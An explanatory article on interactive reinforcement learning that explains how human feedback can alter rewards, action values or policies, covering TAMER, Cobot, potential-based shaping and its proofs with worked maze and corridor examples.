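# Turning human feedback into model updates in interactive learning

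## Where can a person's feedback enter a learning system?

Interactive reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a person watches a system learn a task by trial and error and comments on what it does. Without the person, the system has only a numerical score to learn from, and in many tasks that score comes rarely. A game, for example, may give no points until the last move. A human observer can react to a single step within a second or two. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, give two main reasons to involve such observers: they can speed up learning, and they can convey aims that the written score fails to capture. For a comment to change the program, someone has to decide which stored number it alters.

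In a simple example, the learner (the system in training) is at a junction in a small maze of squares and can step north, south, east or west. It steps east, the short way to the exit, and the teacher, a person at a keyboard with buttons marked "right" and "wrong", presses "right". The program receives the number +1, which it could use in several ways. It could count the number as points, like those earned in the maze. It could instead raise the learner's estimate of how good it is to go east from that junction, or make the learner more likely to go east there without changing any estimates. It could also let the number affect only one upcoming step.

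### The quantities a press could change

In the standard description, each square is a state and each step is an action. The environment reward is the score the task itself gives, here 10 points for reaching the exit and 0 for any other step. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the learner looks for the policy that collects the most reward in the long run. Later reward counts for less, because each further step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the exit's 10 points are worth 10 to a learner one step away, 9 at two steps and 8.1 at three.

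Many learners keep a table of action values. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s,a), is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. The table starts out wrong, and the learner corrects it after every step. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, a survey of the field, give the correction that a method called Q-learning makes:

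Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the learner's new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate of the step's value and the value stored in the table. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of that difference to add to the stored value.

Suppose α = 0.2, the table gives 2.0 for going east from the junction, and the best action in the next square has a value of 5.0. The step east earns 0, so the new estimate of its value is 0 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 4.5. That is 2.5 more than the current entry, and the update adds a fifth of the gap, raising the entry from 2.0 to 2.5. If the entry for north, a longer way round, is 2.8, the learner still rates north higher. The exit's 10 points spread back through the maze in this way, about a square at a time, which is a large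 part of why unaided learning takes so long.

A learner that stores a table of values still needs a rule for choosing actions. One common rule takes the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one occasionally. Another, the softmax, gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to the power Q(s,a), so higher-valued actions are more likely but every action remains possible. Other learners store the policy itself as a set of preferences, which they adjust directly and convert to probabilities with the same softmax. For these learners, the useful quantity is often the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the learner's average behaviour in that state. Suppose a learner goes north and east equally often from the junction, and the values of those actions are 2.8 and 2.5. The average is 2.65, so east has an advantage of −0.15 even though its value is positive.

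### One press at four entry points

Najar and Chetouani arrange these quantities in a pipeline. Reward feeds the values, the values yield a policy, and the policy produces a decision. Some learners skip the values and derive the policy directly from reward. Human input can enter at any stage, and each method is named for the stage where it enters: reward shaping, value shaping, policy shaping and decision biasing.

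In reward shaping the press becomes part of the reward, r′ = r + h, with h = +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong". The step east now earns 1 instead of 0, so the gap in the Q-learning update grows from 2.5 to 3.5 and the entry for east ends at 2.7. The press adds 0.2 to the entry because the learning rate scales praise like any other reward. After a second visit and a second press, if nothing else changes, east stands at 3.26 and has overtaken north. The update for the square before the junction then uses that higher value, and the effect continues back toward the entrance, so praise for one step also reinforces the steps that led to it. Reward is meant to work this way, but it can also lead a learner to walk in circles to collect praise.

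Value shaping adds the press to the action value instead: Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + βh, where β (beta) sets the weight of the feedback. With β = 1, the entry goes from 2.5 to 3.5, which immediately puts east ahead. The rationale is that a teacher who presses "right" has usually already considered the consequences of going east, so the press is comparable to a Q-value and the learner doesn't need to add future presses to it. Najar and Chetouani trace the idea to a 1994 robot-training system in which Dorigo and Colombetti set γ to zero so that each reinforcement counted only for the action just taken. A suitable β depends on the size of the Q-values, which the person pressing the button doesn't know. A bonus of 1 is enough to close the gap between 2.5 and 2.8 but makes little difference to the gap between 25 and 80. Poole and Lee likewise object that the right size for any numerical feedback depends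 on the problem and is hard to choose.

Policy shaping uses feedback to change the policy directly, bypassing both reward and values. Suppose a learner stores a preference for each direction at the junction, and all four are equal, so each direction has a probability of 25%. The simplest rule that Najar and Chetouani list adds the feedback, times a step size, to the preference for the action taken. With a step size of 1, a single "right" as feedback for going east raises the probability of east to 48%. Estimates of future reward don't change, so no extra value passes back to the square before the junction. A variant also multiplies the change by the gradient of the policy's logarithm, so praise for an action the learner already takes nearly every time has very little effect.

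Decision biasing changes only the learner's next choice, not its policy or values. A "right" press fits badly here because it arrives after the step. The designer would have to interpret it as "do the same next time", send the learner east on its next visit to the junction, and then discard the press. In practice, decision biasing is used for advice given before the step, and Najar and Chetouani list no method that uses evaluations this way. The teacher might narrow the choice to north or east, or name one direction. Where movements are continuous, the learner can blend its intended action with the teacher's, as one robot in the survey did by executing a weighted average of the two. The learner retains only what it gets from the ordinary update after the step, which in the maze is the move from 2.0 to 2.5.

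It is also an open question whether such input has a lasting effect on human learners. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* compares two accounts of how people imitate, decision biasing and value shaping. If imitation is only decision biasing, watching someone else choose nudges the watcher's exploration but doesn't change their learned values. In value shaping, the observed choices accumulate in those values and continue to influence the watcher. Only value shaping can also explain learning from others when the watcher has no choice to make.

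### Using each press, or predicting it

In all the maze examples so far, the learner applied each press as it came. The alternative is to build a model of the teacher first. Najar and Chetouani call these approaches "model-free" and "model-based", which can be confusing because elsewhere in reinforcement learning the terms usually refer to a model of the environment. A feedback model is either a learned prediction of the feedback a person would give or an explicit assumption about how feedback comes about.

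To build a model of the person's feedback, the program records squares, actions and presses and fits a function Ĥ(s,a) to them. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, works this way. The original version takes the action with the highest predicted approval and ignores environment reward. Later versions combine Ĥ with the task's own reward, and can use the prediction wherever they could use a raw press. The program may add βĤ(s,a) to the reward or to the action value. It may also add this term only when comparing actions, leaving the stored values unchanged, or let the model choose some of the actions. Najar and Chetouani classify the last two methods as policy shaping. Both resemble decision biasing, but they keep a model that continues to influence later choices, while pure decision biasing keeps no model.

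Giving continuous feedback demands a lot of a person's attention, as Poole and Lee point out, and a model of the teacher's feedback can stand in when the teacher is away. It also covers squares where the teacher never gave feedback. If the teacher has approved of moving east at three squares in a corridor, the model will probably predict approval at the fourth. It will probably predict the same in the next corridor, even though that corridor may be a dead end. A direct method that uses a plain table of squares and actions can't make that mistake, because it never assumes feedback the teacher didn't give.

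Designers also choose what the program predicts. A program that treats feedback as a quantity uses regression to estimate how good the action was. One that treats it as a category estimates how likely the action is to be right. Advise, a policy-shaping method from 2013, treats feedback as a category and assumes that each label is correct with a fixed probability.

### What the teacher can send

A press of "right" or "wrong" is evaluative feedback, a judgement of what the learner just did that does not specify what it should have done. Giving this feedback requires little of the teacher. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, observe that the teacher has to judge the behaviour accurately but need not be able to perform the task. Each press also provides little information. Suppose exactly one of the four directions at the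 junction is best, and all four are equally likely. A reliable "right" identifies the best direction, which provides two bits of information. A reliable "wrong" rules out only one direction, which provides about 0.4 bits, and a learner that starts by moving at random will hear "wrong" three times out of four.

A correction also comes after the step, but it gives a better action, as in "not north, east". The program has to attach it to the state the learner has just left, not the one it is in now. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally defines a correction to a whole stretch of behaviour ξ as a change Δξ, supplied by the person, such that ξ + Δξ is preferable to ξ. Under this definition, the corrected behaviour need not be the best possible, so a program that treats every correction as the right answer assumes more than the person may have meant.

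Advice about the next action comes before the learner acts, so it can prevent a mistake, but the teacher has to know the answer in time to give it, which is hard in a fast task. In a demonstration, the teacher carries out the task, for instance by steering the learner through the maze with a joystick. Najar and Chetouani define advice as what a teacher can communicate without executing the task, so they don't count demonstration as advice. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* treats a demonstration as independent of anything the learner has done and generally assumes that it is optimal by the person's own standards. That assumption may fail when the controls are hard to use, as when a person steers a robot arm with a joystick.

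Finally, the teacher can watch two clips of the learner's behaviour and say which is better. This suits tasks in which single steps are hard to judge, such as controlling a simulated body with many joints and a non-human shape. In the work that Zhang and colleagues review, the clips last one or two seconds, and the feedback can cover as little as 1% of the learner's actions. However, each judgement applies to a whole clip and does not show which steps led to it. Comparisons are also the usual feedback for language models, where they are used to train a reward model, a network that scores outputs. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that people now often use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean only learning from preferences. They consider pairwise comparison a very limited form of human expression.

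Metz and colleagues also describe a scheme by Jeon and colleagues that treats all these signals as choices from a set of options. The options may be two buttons, four directions, two clips, or every possible route through the maze. With a larger set, the learner can infer more from a single choice, but the teacher has to know more to choose well.

### The same words for different things

The same feedback signal can enter a learning system at different points. If a person advises "east", a program can reward the learner for going east, raise the Q-value of east, or make east more probable. It can use an evaluation, such as a button press meaning "correct", in the same three ways. Yet some papers tie the name of the mechanism to the type of signal. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*,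 write that evaluations and next-action advice are "commonly referred to as reward-shaping and policy-shaping respectively". *Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback* uses "policy shaping" in almost the opposite way, to mean that an evaluation changes the probability of the action just taken. The word "shaping" also has two senses. Poole and Lee, who call the field's terminology "quite chaotically defined", use it for adding to a reward, a value or a policy, while Knox and Stone had used it for reinforcing partial behaviours on the way to a complex one.

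These labels affect how people read experiments. Bignold and colleagues had ten people evaluate a learner's actions and ten others advise it on its next action. The advisers were more accurate and kept going for longer. This is evidence, from twenty participants, about which signal people are better at giving. It has no bearing on where a program should use the signal, though anyone who takes the labels literally could cite it as support for policy shaping.

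Accounts of Advise disagree about what kind of feedback it uses. Bignold and colleagues say the teacher recommends an action, which conveys three bits when there are eight actions, compared with one bit for TAMER's yes or no. They suggest that this difference may have biased an earlier comparison of the two methods in favour of Advise. But Zhang and colleagues say Advise learns from "right" and "wrong" labels, and Najar and Chetouani also class its input as evaluative. If they are correct, Advise's feedback carried no more bits than TAMER's, and the difference in results must come from how each program used its feedback.

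Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sorts the same methods by a different test, namely what becomes of the task's own reward. Only a method that adds a term to it counts as reward shaping. Putting something else in its place is reward replacement. Spreading it differently over steps, or rescoring a step against a different goal, is redistribution or relabelling. A method that leaves the reward alone and acts elsewhere, on the policy for example, is "reward-adjacent" guidance. The narrow definition has a purpose, because the standard proofs that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged apply directly only to added terms. The result is that one method can carry several labels:

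| Source | TAMER | Advise |
|---|---|---|
| Najar and Chetouani | A feedback model whose predictions can shape reward, values or policy | Policy shaping, from evaluations |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reward shaping | Policy shaping, from "right" and "wrong" labels |
| Bignold and colleagues | Evaluative advice, hence "reward-shaping" | Next-action advice, hence "policy-shaping" |
| Bahrpeyma | Reward replacement | Reward-adjacent guidance |

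Of the 21 methods in Bahrpeyma's count that add a term to the reward and revise it during training, none uses live human interaction. However, Najar and Chetouani list several systems that add human feedback to the reward, some with raw presses and some with Ĥ. The difference comes from which papers were counted, and Bahrpeyma warns that the figures describe the reviewed set rather than the field.

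## What happens when feedback is added to the reward?

Reward shaping is easy to implement. Every reinforcement learner already takes in a reward, so a program can add a teacher's +1 to that reward without changing how the learner stores values or chooses actions. This works for a table of Q-values, a neural network, or a learner that keeps no values. The learner's ordinary updates then carry the judgement back to earlier steps, as they did in the maze, so a teacher who praises a robot for grasping a cup doesn't also have to praise it for reaching.

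An early public trial was Cobot, a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chatted in shared rooms. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe how, over five months in 2000, the program learned when to speak up in a crowded public room. Every few minutes it took one of nine actions, such as staying silent, raising a topic, introducing two users or starting a "roll call", a word game popular there. Users could type "reward" or "punish" in response. The program also counted a hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment. The same team noted in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2000) that users had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from them. Each signal counted towards Cobot's most recent action, and the standard updates passed it back to earlier ones. Cobot had no task score, so this feedback was its entire reward.

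Cobot kept separate values for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room, so that one active user couldn't dominate its behavior. 254 users gave 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every twenty actions. Most users gave very few, and for most of them the learned policy stayed close to random. The most active, "User M", gave feedback 594 times, and the policy learned for that user chose roll calls with probability 0.99. "User S" gave feedback only 69 times but had clear preferences, and Cobot learned to make social comments for that user 38% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Reward from people was therefore enough to teach Cobot when a user had a clear preference and gave enough feedback.

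### When praise pays better than the goal

Most tasks, unlike Cobot's, have a score of their own, and praise can compete with it. Suppose a learner in a corridor is three steps from a goal worth 10 points, paid on arrival, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The teacher gives +1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. Going straight there is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² × (1 + 10) ≈ 12.8

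The learner can also step forward, step back, and repeat this for ever. It then collects +1 on every second step, which is worth

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

A learner that maximises its total reward will therefore never reach the goal, and the better its learning algorithm, the more reliably it will pace. Smaller bonuses help, but in this corridor the bonus has to be below about 0.2, and the person pressing the button has no way of knowing that threshold. A real teacher would probably notice the pacing and stop pressing, but a feedback model trained on the earlier presses would keep predicting praise for every forward step, however many times the learner has taken it.

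The best-known case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The learner rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

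Designers still run into this problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or delay their ending. A bonus given once for reaching a milestone can't accumulate in this way, but it can still give a worse route the higher total reward.

### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

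Pacing pays in the corridor because a step back costs nothing. If each step back cost about as much as a step forward earned, a round trip would bring in almost nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this observation into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is then

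F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) compares this expression to a derivative taken along the learner's path. The learner is rewarded for the change in potential, so it gains nothing lasting by repeatedly returning to a promising state.

The theorem states that adding F to the reward leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was, whatever numbers the designer chose for Φ. To prove it, add up the discounted shaping rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

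[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), which cancel. The terms for later states cancel in the same way, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If the path ends in a terminal state, the designer must set the potential there to zero, which removes the first term. If the path never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows, because of the factor γᵀ. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started.

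Shaping therefore changes the return of every course of action from a given state by the same amount. If Q and Q′ are the action values without and with shaping, then Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state can't change which action has the highest value. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, adds that the identity holds for every policy, not just the best one, so a policy that is nearly the best in the shaped task is also nearly the best in the original.

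In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so the starting square has a potential of −3. The three forward steps now earn 1.02, 1.01 and 1, which total exactly 3 after discounting. A learner that paces back and forth forever earns 1.02 for each step forward and loses 0.97 for each step back, and its discounted total is also exactly 3. A learner that stands still forever earns 0.03 a step, which again totals 3 after discounting.

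| Behaviour | Environment reward alone | With +1 for each forward step | With Φ = minus the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | 9.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Pace for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 3 |

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is safe if the designer knows nothing about how the task's states connect, because any other form produces a worse policy in at least one task. A designer who does know the task can safely use more kinds of added reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) gives the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies of a given task.

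The choice of Φ affects how soon the learner finds the best policy, but not which policy is best. The ideal Φ is the true value of each state, because the shaped values are then zero everywhere and the learner has almost nothing left to learn. Ng and colleagues approximated this in a grid where each step had a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8. They roughly estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as Φ. The learner then needed substantially less time.

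Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that receives these shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Φ in its table of action values. This is another way to see why the method is safe, since the potential acts as an initial guess that experience gradually overwrites. The +1 for every forward step, by contrast, is given again at each visit, so its effect does not fade.

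### Why a teacher's presses don't form a potential

Without discounting, potential-based rewards sum to zero around any closed loop. For a teacher's presses to have this property, the teacher would have to criticise every retreat exactly as strongly as they had praised the advance. With discounting, the required amounts are even odder, such as the 1.02 and −0.97 in the corridor.

The formula also depends only on the states before and after the step, while a teacher judges the action. A learner stays on the same square whether it walks into a wall or waits, so F has to be the same in both cases, but a teacher might well press "wrong" only when it walks into the wall.

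Feedback also changes as the learner learns. Isbell and colleagues found that novelty mattered a lot in LambdaMOO, and that features users enjoyed at first could later irritate them. Users M and S gave less feedback as Cobot's learned policies came to match their preferences. The average reward fell over the five months despite this better match, and the researchers concluded that average reward was a poor measure of success.

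Some of the feedback is wrong or is credited to the wrong action. Cobot still had its older, fixed routines for answering people, and users sometimes rewarded one of those replies. The program then credited the reward to the last action it had chosen itself.

Unconstrained shaping can still be useful. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) showed people recordings of a learner playing Atari games and asked them to mark states and actions as good or bad. A group of neural networks learned from these labels to predict the best action. The program added 1 to the reward whenever the learner's action matched the prediction, provided the networks agreed closely enough with one another. Xiao and colleagues expected the labels to drift and contain errors, so they used this agreement test to guard against unreliable predictions. Their learner scored about 180 in *Bowling*, against about 150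 for a human expert, and equalled the expert in *Skiing*. Because the bonus did not have the potential form, success in these two games does not guarantee success in others.

### From advice on actions to a potential

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attached the potential to state-action pairs, so that it could express a preference for going east over going north. In their look-ahead advice, the shaping reward also depends on a′, the action the learner takes next:

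F(s,a,s′,a′) = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

The potentials along a path still cancel, except for −Φ(s,a), which differs between actions. The shaped values therefore rank the actions wrongly. To correct this, the learner has to add the potential back when choosing an action, by picking the one with the highest Q′(s,a) + Φ(s,a).

A teacher's approval still doesn't translate well into this form. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) imagine an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If that action leads from the first state to the second, the added reward is 1 − 1 = 0, ignoring the discount, and the encouragement disappears. To avoid this, the expert would have to know how the states connect.

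Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted a teacher to be able to state any reward at all, written R†, and have the program find a potential to match. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, keeps a second table, Φ(s,a), alongside the action values and trains it on the teacher's reward with its sign reversed. After each step the program makes the update

Φ(s,a) ← Φ(s,a) + β [ −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) ]

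where β is the second table's learning rate. Once the table has settled, the bracket averages zero, which means that γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) averages R†(s,a). The left-hand side is the look-ahead shaping reward, so the learner receives what the teacher specified, in the form of a difference of potentials.

Because Φ keeps changing, the proof must cover a time-dependent potential. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the original theorem still holds under such changes when the potential depends on the state alone. Harutyunyan and colleagues extended the argument to state-action pairs and found that the shaping rewards add up to −Φ₀(s,a), where Φ₀ is the initial table. If Φ₀ is zero, no correction is needed, and the learner can take the action with the highest shaped value.

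They tested the method first on a 20 × 20 grid, with advice that rewarded every move right or down, towards the goal in the far corner. A learner that received this advice as plain reward got worse over 100 episodes, having found a loop that paid. The learner with the dynamic potential reached the goal sooner than one with no advice. The second test was cart-pole, in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, here for up to 10,000 steps. The advice rewarded pushing the cart the way the pole was leaning. The figures are average steps in the last tenth of training, first with the best discount factor for each method and then with 0.8 for all:

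| Use of the advice | Best γ for each | γ = 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Added to the reward as it stands | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Used directly as a potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Not used; potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Dynamic potential-based advice | 9,982 | 8,662 |

Plain addition did much better here than on the grid, because looping does no harm when the goal is to keep going. The dynamic method did best in both columns, and its lead was much wider when every method had to use the same discount factor.

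### The error in the proof

Five years later, a team that included Harutyunyan showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) that the guarantee was false. They summed the shaping rewards from the time of an actual decision. A learner that chooses at time t will receive γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ, then γ(γΦₜ₊₂ − Φₜ₊₁), and so on. The terms cancel down to −Φₜ(s,a), the potential at that moment. The starting value Φ₀ is therefore the right correction only for the learner's first action. By the second decision, the table of potentials may no longer be zero, and its entries differ between actions, so they distort the ranking.

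The method's success condition, that the shaping reward equals the teacher's reward on average once Φ has settled, also supports this conclusion. A learner that acts on the shaped values then maximises the environment reward plus the raw advice, the same sum that made the bicycle ride in circles.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a four-square grid with γ set to 0.3, where reaching the goal earned 1 point and an expert gave +1 for moves away from it. For a learner next to the goal, stepping in is worth 1, while stepping away and back forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, if the learner receives the full advice reward each time. The learner with dynamic advice did not settle on the best policy, even with more exploration at the start. A corrected version, which added the current Φₜ back at every choice, found the best policy.

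When the expert gave good advice, rewarding moves towards the goal, the corrected learner was slower than one with no advice. The second table learns the advice with its sign reversed, so the potential of a recommended action keeps falling. Suppose it has gone from −0.2 to −0.8. The learner's shaped value still reflects a bonus of about 0.2 from earlier updates, but the correction now subtracts 0.8, leaving the recommended action with a penalty of 0.6. The correction made the method safe with bad advice but removed its ability to speed up learning.

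Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The learner keeps ordinary action values, Q(s,a), based on the environment reward, and the second table, Φ(s,a), as before. It takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a), where the minus sign restores the advice to its original direction. The weight ξ (xi) starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the advice has no influence, and the learner can converge on the best policy. PIES recovered from the bad expert on the small grid, and with good advice it learned faster than an unadvised learner on the large grid and in cart-pole.

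The rate at which ξ falls matters a good deal. On the small grid, the best setting removed the advice over 5 episodes when the expert was bad and over 50 when the expert was good. Behboudian and colleagues chose these rates knowing whether the expert was good or bad, which a designer with an unfamiliar teacher does not know. PIES is also policy shaping rather than reward shaping in Najar and Chetouani's scheme.

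### Letting the judge rate states

Researchers have kept looking for a safe way to convert any shaping reward, for instance in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), which accepts the correction to dynamic advice. Another option avoids the difficulty by asking for judgements of states. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that handles both images and text to help build a potential that estimates how close a state is to the goal, and refines the potential throughout training. The flaw in dynamic advice doesn't affect this design, because the leftover term, −Φₜ(s), changes over time but at any one moment is the same for every action in the state.

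That argument assumes that the learner's estimates stay current with the potential. Many learners train on stored experience, and a step recorded last week may include a shaping reward computed from last week's potential. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that the guarantee still holds for learners that estimate values from their own earlier estimates, as long as the shaped reward is consistent throughout those calculations. Bahrpeyma also lists stored experience and reward rescaling among the features of current systems that can stop the classical result from holding.

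Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the best policy, not how long it takes to find. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* points out that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by drawing exploration towards useless parts of the task. The paper's pilot ran without the shaping, so it offers no evidence on whether a language model's feedback helps or hinders learning. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They found that it sped up learning only marginally, but was less sensitive to its weight than ordinary shaping.

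A potential can mislead a learner even when it measures distance correctly. Suppose there is a pit beside the first square of the corridor, and falling in ends the episode with no points. Terminal states must have a potential of zero, so the fall immediately earns 0 − (−3) = 3 in shaping, while a step towards the goal earns 1.02. Over a whole episode the shaping comes to 3 in both cases, so only the 10 points at the goal make the corridor better, and a learner that has never reached the goal has not yet received them. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates this effect for a navigation task with lava. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earns 0.5 in shaping, and the best step forward earns at most 0.12.

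Adding 3 to the potential of every square that doesn't end the episode removes the bonus for falling in. It also makes the shaping reward for the last step to the goal −2, which is subtracted from the 10 points. The best policy is the same under both versions, but a learner's rewards in its first few hundred steps are quite different.

Another drawback of the guarantee, whatever the potential, is that it preserves the policy that is best under the environment reward. This is useful only if that reward already describes what people want. *medR* (2026) makes this objection in medicine, where the basic reward in its treatment task records only whether the patient dies. It keeps potentials as measures of the patient's health but uses them to redesign the reward, giving up strict invariance. The same objection applies when teachers step in because the score leaves something out. If the shortest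 way to the exit crosses a flower bed and the score counts only steps, a learner with a potential that keeps the guarantee will end up crossing the bed, however consistently its teacher objected.

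## Should a model of the teacher change what the learner values, or only what it does?

A learner whose score counts only steps can still avoid the flower bed if the teacher's judgement replaces the score. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a feedback-model method whose original version makes this replacement.

The method has the same rationale as value shaping, which is that people already consider an action's consequences when they press a feedback button. A person who sees a chess program expose its queen can press "wrong" without waiting for the program to lose. Knox, Taylor and Stone, in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, therefore liken human feedback to an action value that is noisy and arrives slightly late. The noise comes from people who make mistakes, get bored or have low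 standards.

### Fitting a function to the presses

At every time step, TAMER adds up the teacher's button presses since the last step to get a number h. If h is not zero, the program moves the model's prediction for the action just taken part of the way towards h. Suppose the model predicts 0.2 for going east from the junction and the teacher presses the button for approval, so that h = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction rises by a tenth of the gap, to 0.28. If h is zero, the original version makes no update, because the teacher may have looked away or may have stopped pressing once the learner was doing well. In either case, the program then reads the new state, computes the model's prediction Ĥ(s,a) for every available action and takes the action with the highest value.

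This is regression, a form of supervised learning, and any regression method that updates as data arrive will work. Knox and Stone used a weighted sum of features of the state and action, and the later Deep TAMER uses a deep neural network. Knox and Stone suggest giving recent presses more weight, since teachers probably raise their standards as the learner improves. The predictions don't have to match the size of the teacher's presses. If they rank the actions in each state as the teacher would, the learner makes the same choices as it would with a perfect model.

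A learner normally has to try actions other than its top choice to discover better ones. A TAMER learner always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback and relies on the teacher to drive exploration. Each time the teacher says "wrong", the prediction for that action falls, and once another action's prediction is higher, the learner tries that one. This fails if the teacher doesn't know about the best action.

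### Which action was the press for?

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris and on mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. In Tetris, they counted each placement of a piece as one action. The learner took less than one action a second, so the program could credit feedback to the latest action. In mountain car, an action lasted about 0.15 seconds, so the learner had started another action by the time a person reacted.

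TAMER handles this with a probability distribution f over the delay between an action and the press it provokes. An action's share of the credit is the probability that the press referred to it, which is the area under f for the time the action occupied:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, where x is the time before the press and runs from the action's end to its start

Suppose a press refers with equal probability to any moment from 0.8 to 0.2 seconds before it, actions last 0.3 seconds, and the press comes just as an action ends. The period in question is 0.6 seconds long, and three actions overlap with it:

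| Action | Seconds before the press | Overlap with the period | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.3 to 0 | 0.1 s | 1/6 |
| The one before | 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.3 s | 1/2 |
| The one before that | 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.2 s | 1/3 |

The latest action gets the least credit because the teacher has barely had time to react to it. The 2009 algorithm predicts the press by averaging its predictions for the three actions, weighted by credit, and divides the correction in the same proportions. With a press of +1 and a step size of 0.3, three predictions that start at zero rise by 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10. Later versions label each action with the sum of the shares it receives from all nearby presses.

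The designer has to guess the distribution of feedback delays. For mountain car, Knox and Stone assumed delays spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, reasoning that nobody reacts in under 0.2 seconds. The method also assumes that feedback always refers to past actions. If a teacher sees the car about to make a good move and presses early, the method credits whatever came before the move. Knox and colleagues warned the students in their study against doing this.

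Nine people taught the Tetris learners and nineteen taught the mountain car learners, and at least a quarter of each group could not program. By their third game, the Tetris learners were clearing about 66 lines a game. Knox and Stone had needed hundreds of games to get an unaided learner to about 30. Methods that search directly for a good policy eventually did far better, and one reached 586,103 lines, but only after 3,000 games. In mountain car, the taught learners beat a well-tuned unaided learner for the first five attempts, or episodes. After that, they performed about equally well.

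### Why TAMER looks no further than the current action

TAMER sets the discount factor γ for human feedback to zero to avoid counting the same consequences repeatedly. Predicted feedback then serves directly as the action value, so regression is enough to learn it. The drawback is that the model captures what to do in each state but not the task's goal, so the teacher has to supervise every kind of step.

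Knox and Stone found in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that other designers had also used low discount factors for human reward, without remarking on it. Discount factors for a programmed reward are rarely below 0.9, but Cobot's was 0.7, and other systems that learned from people used 0.75. One used 0.99, but its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second ahead counted for only about 13% of its value.

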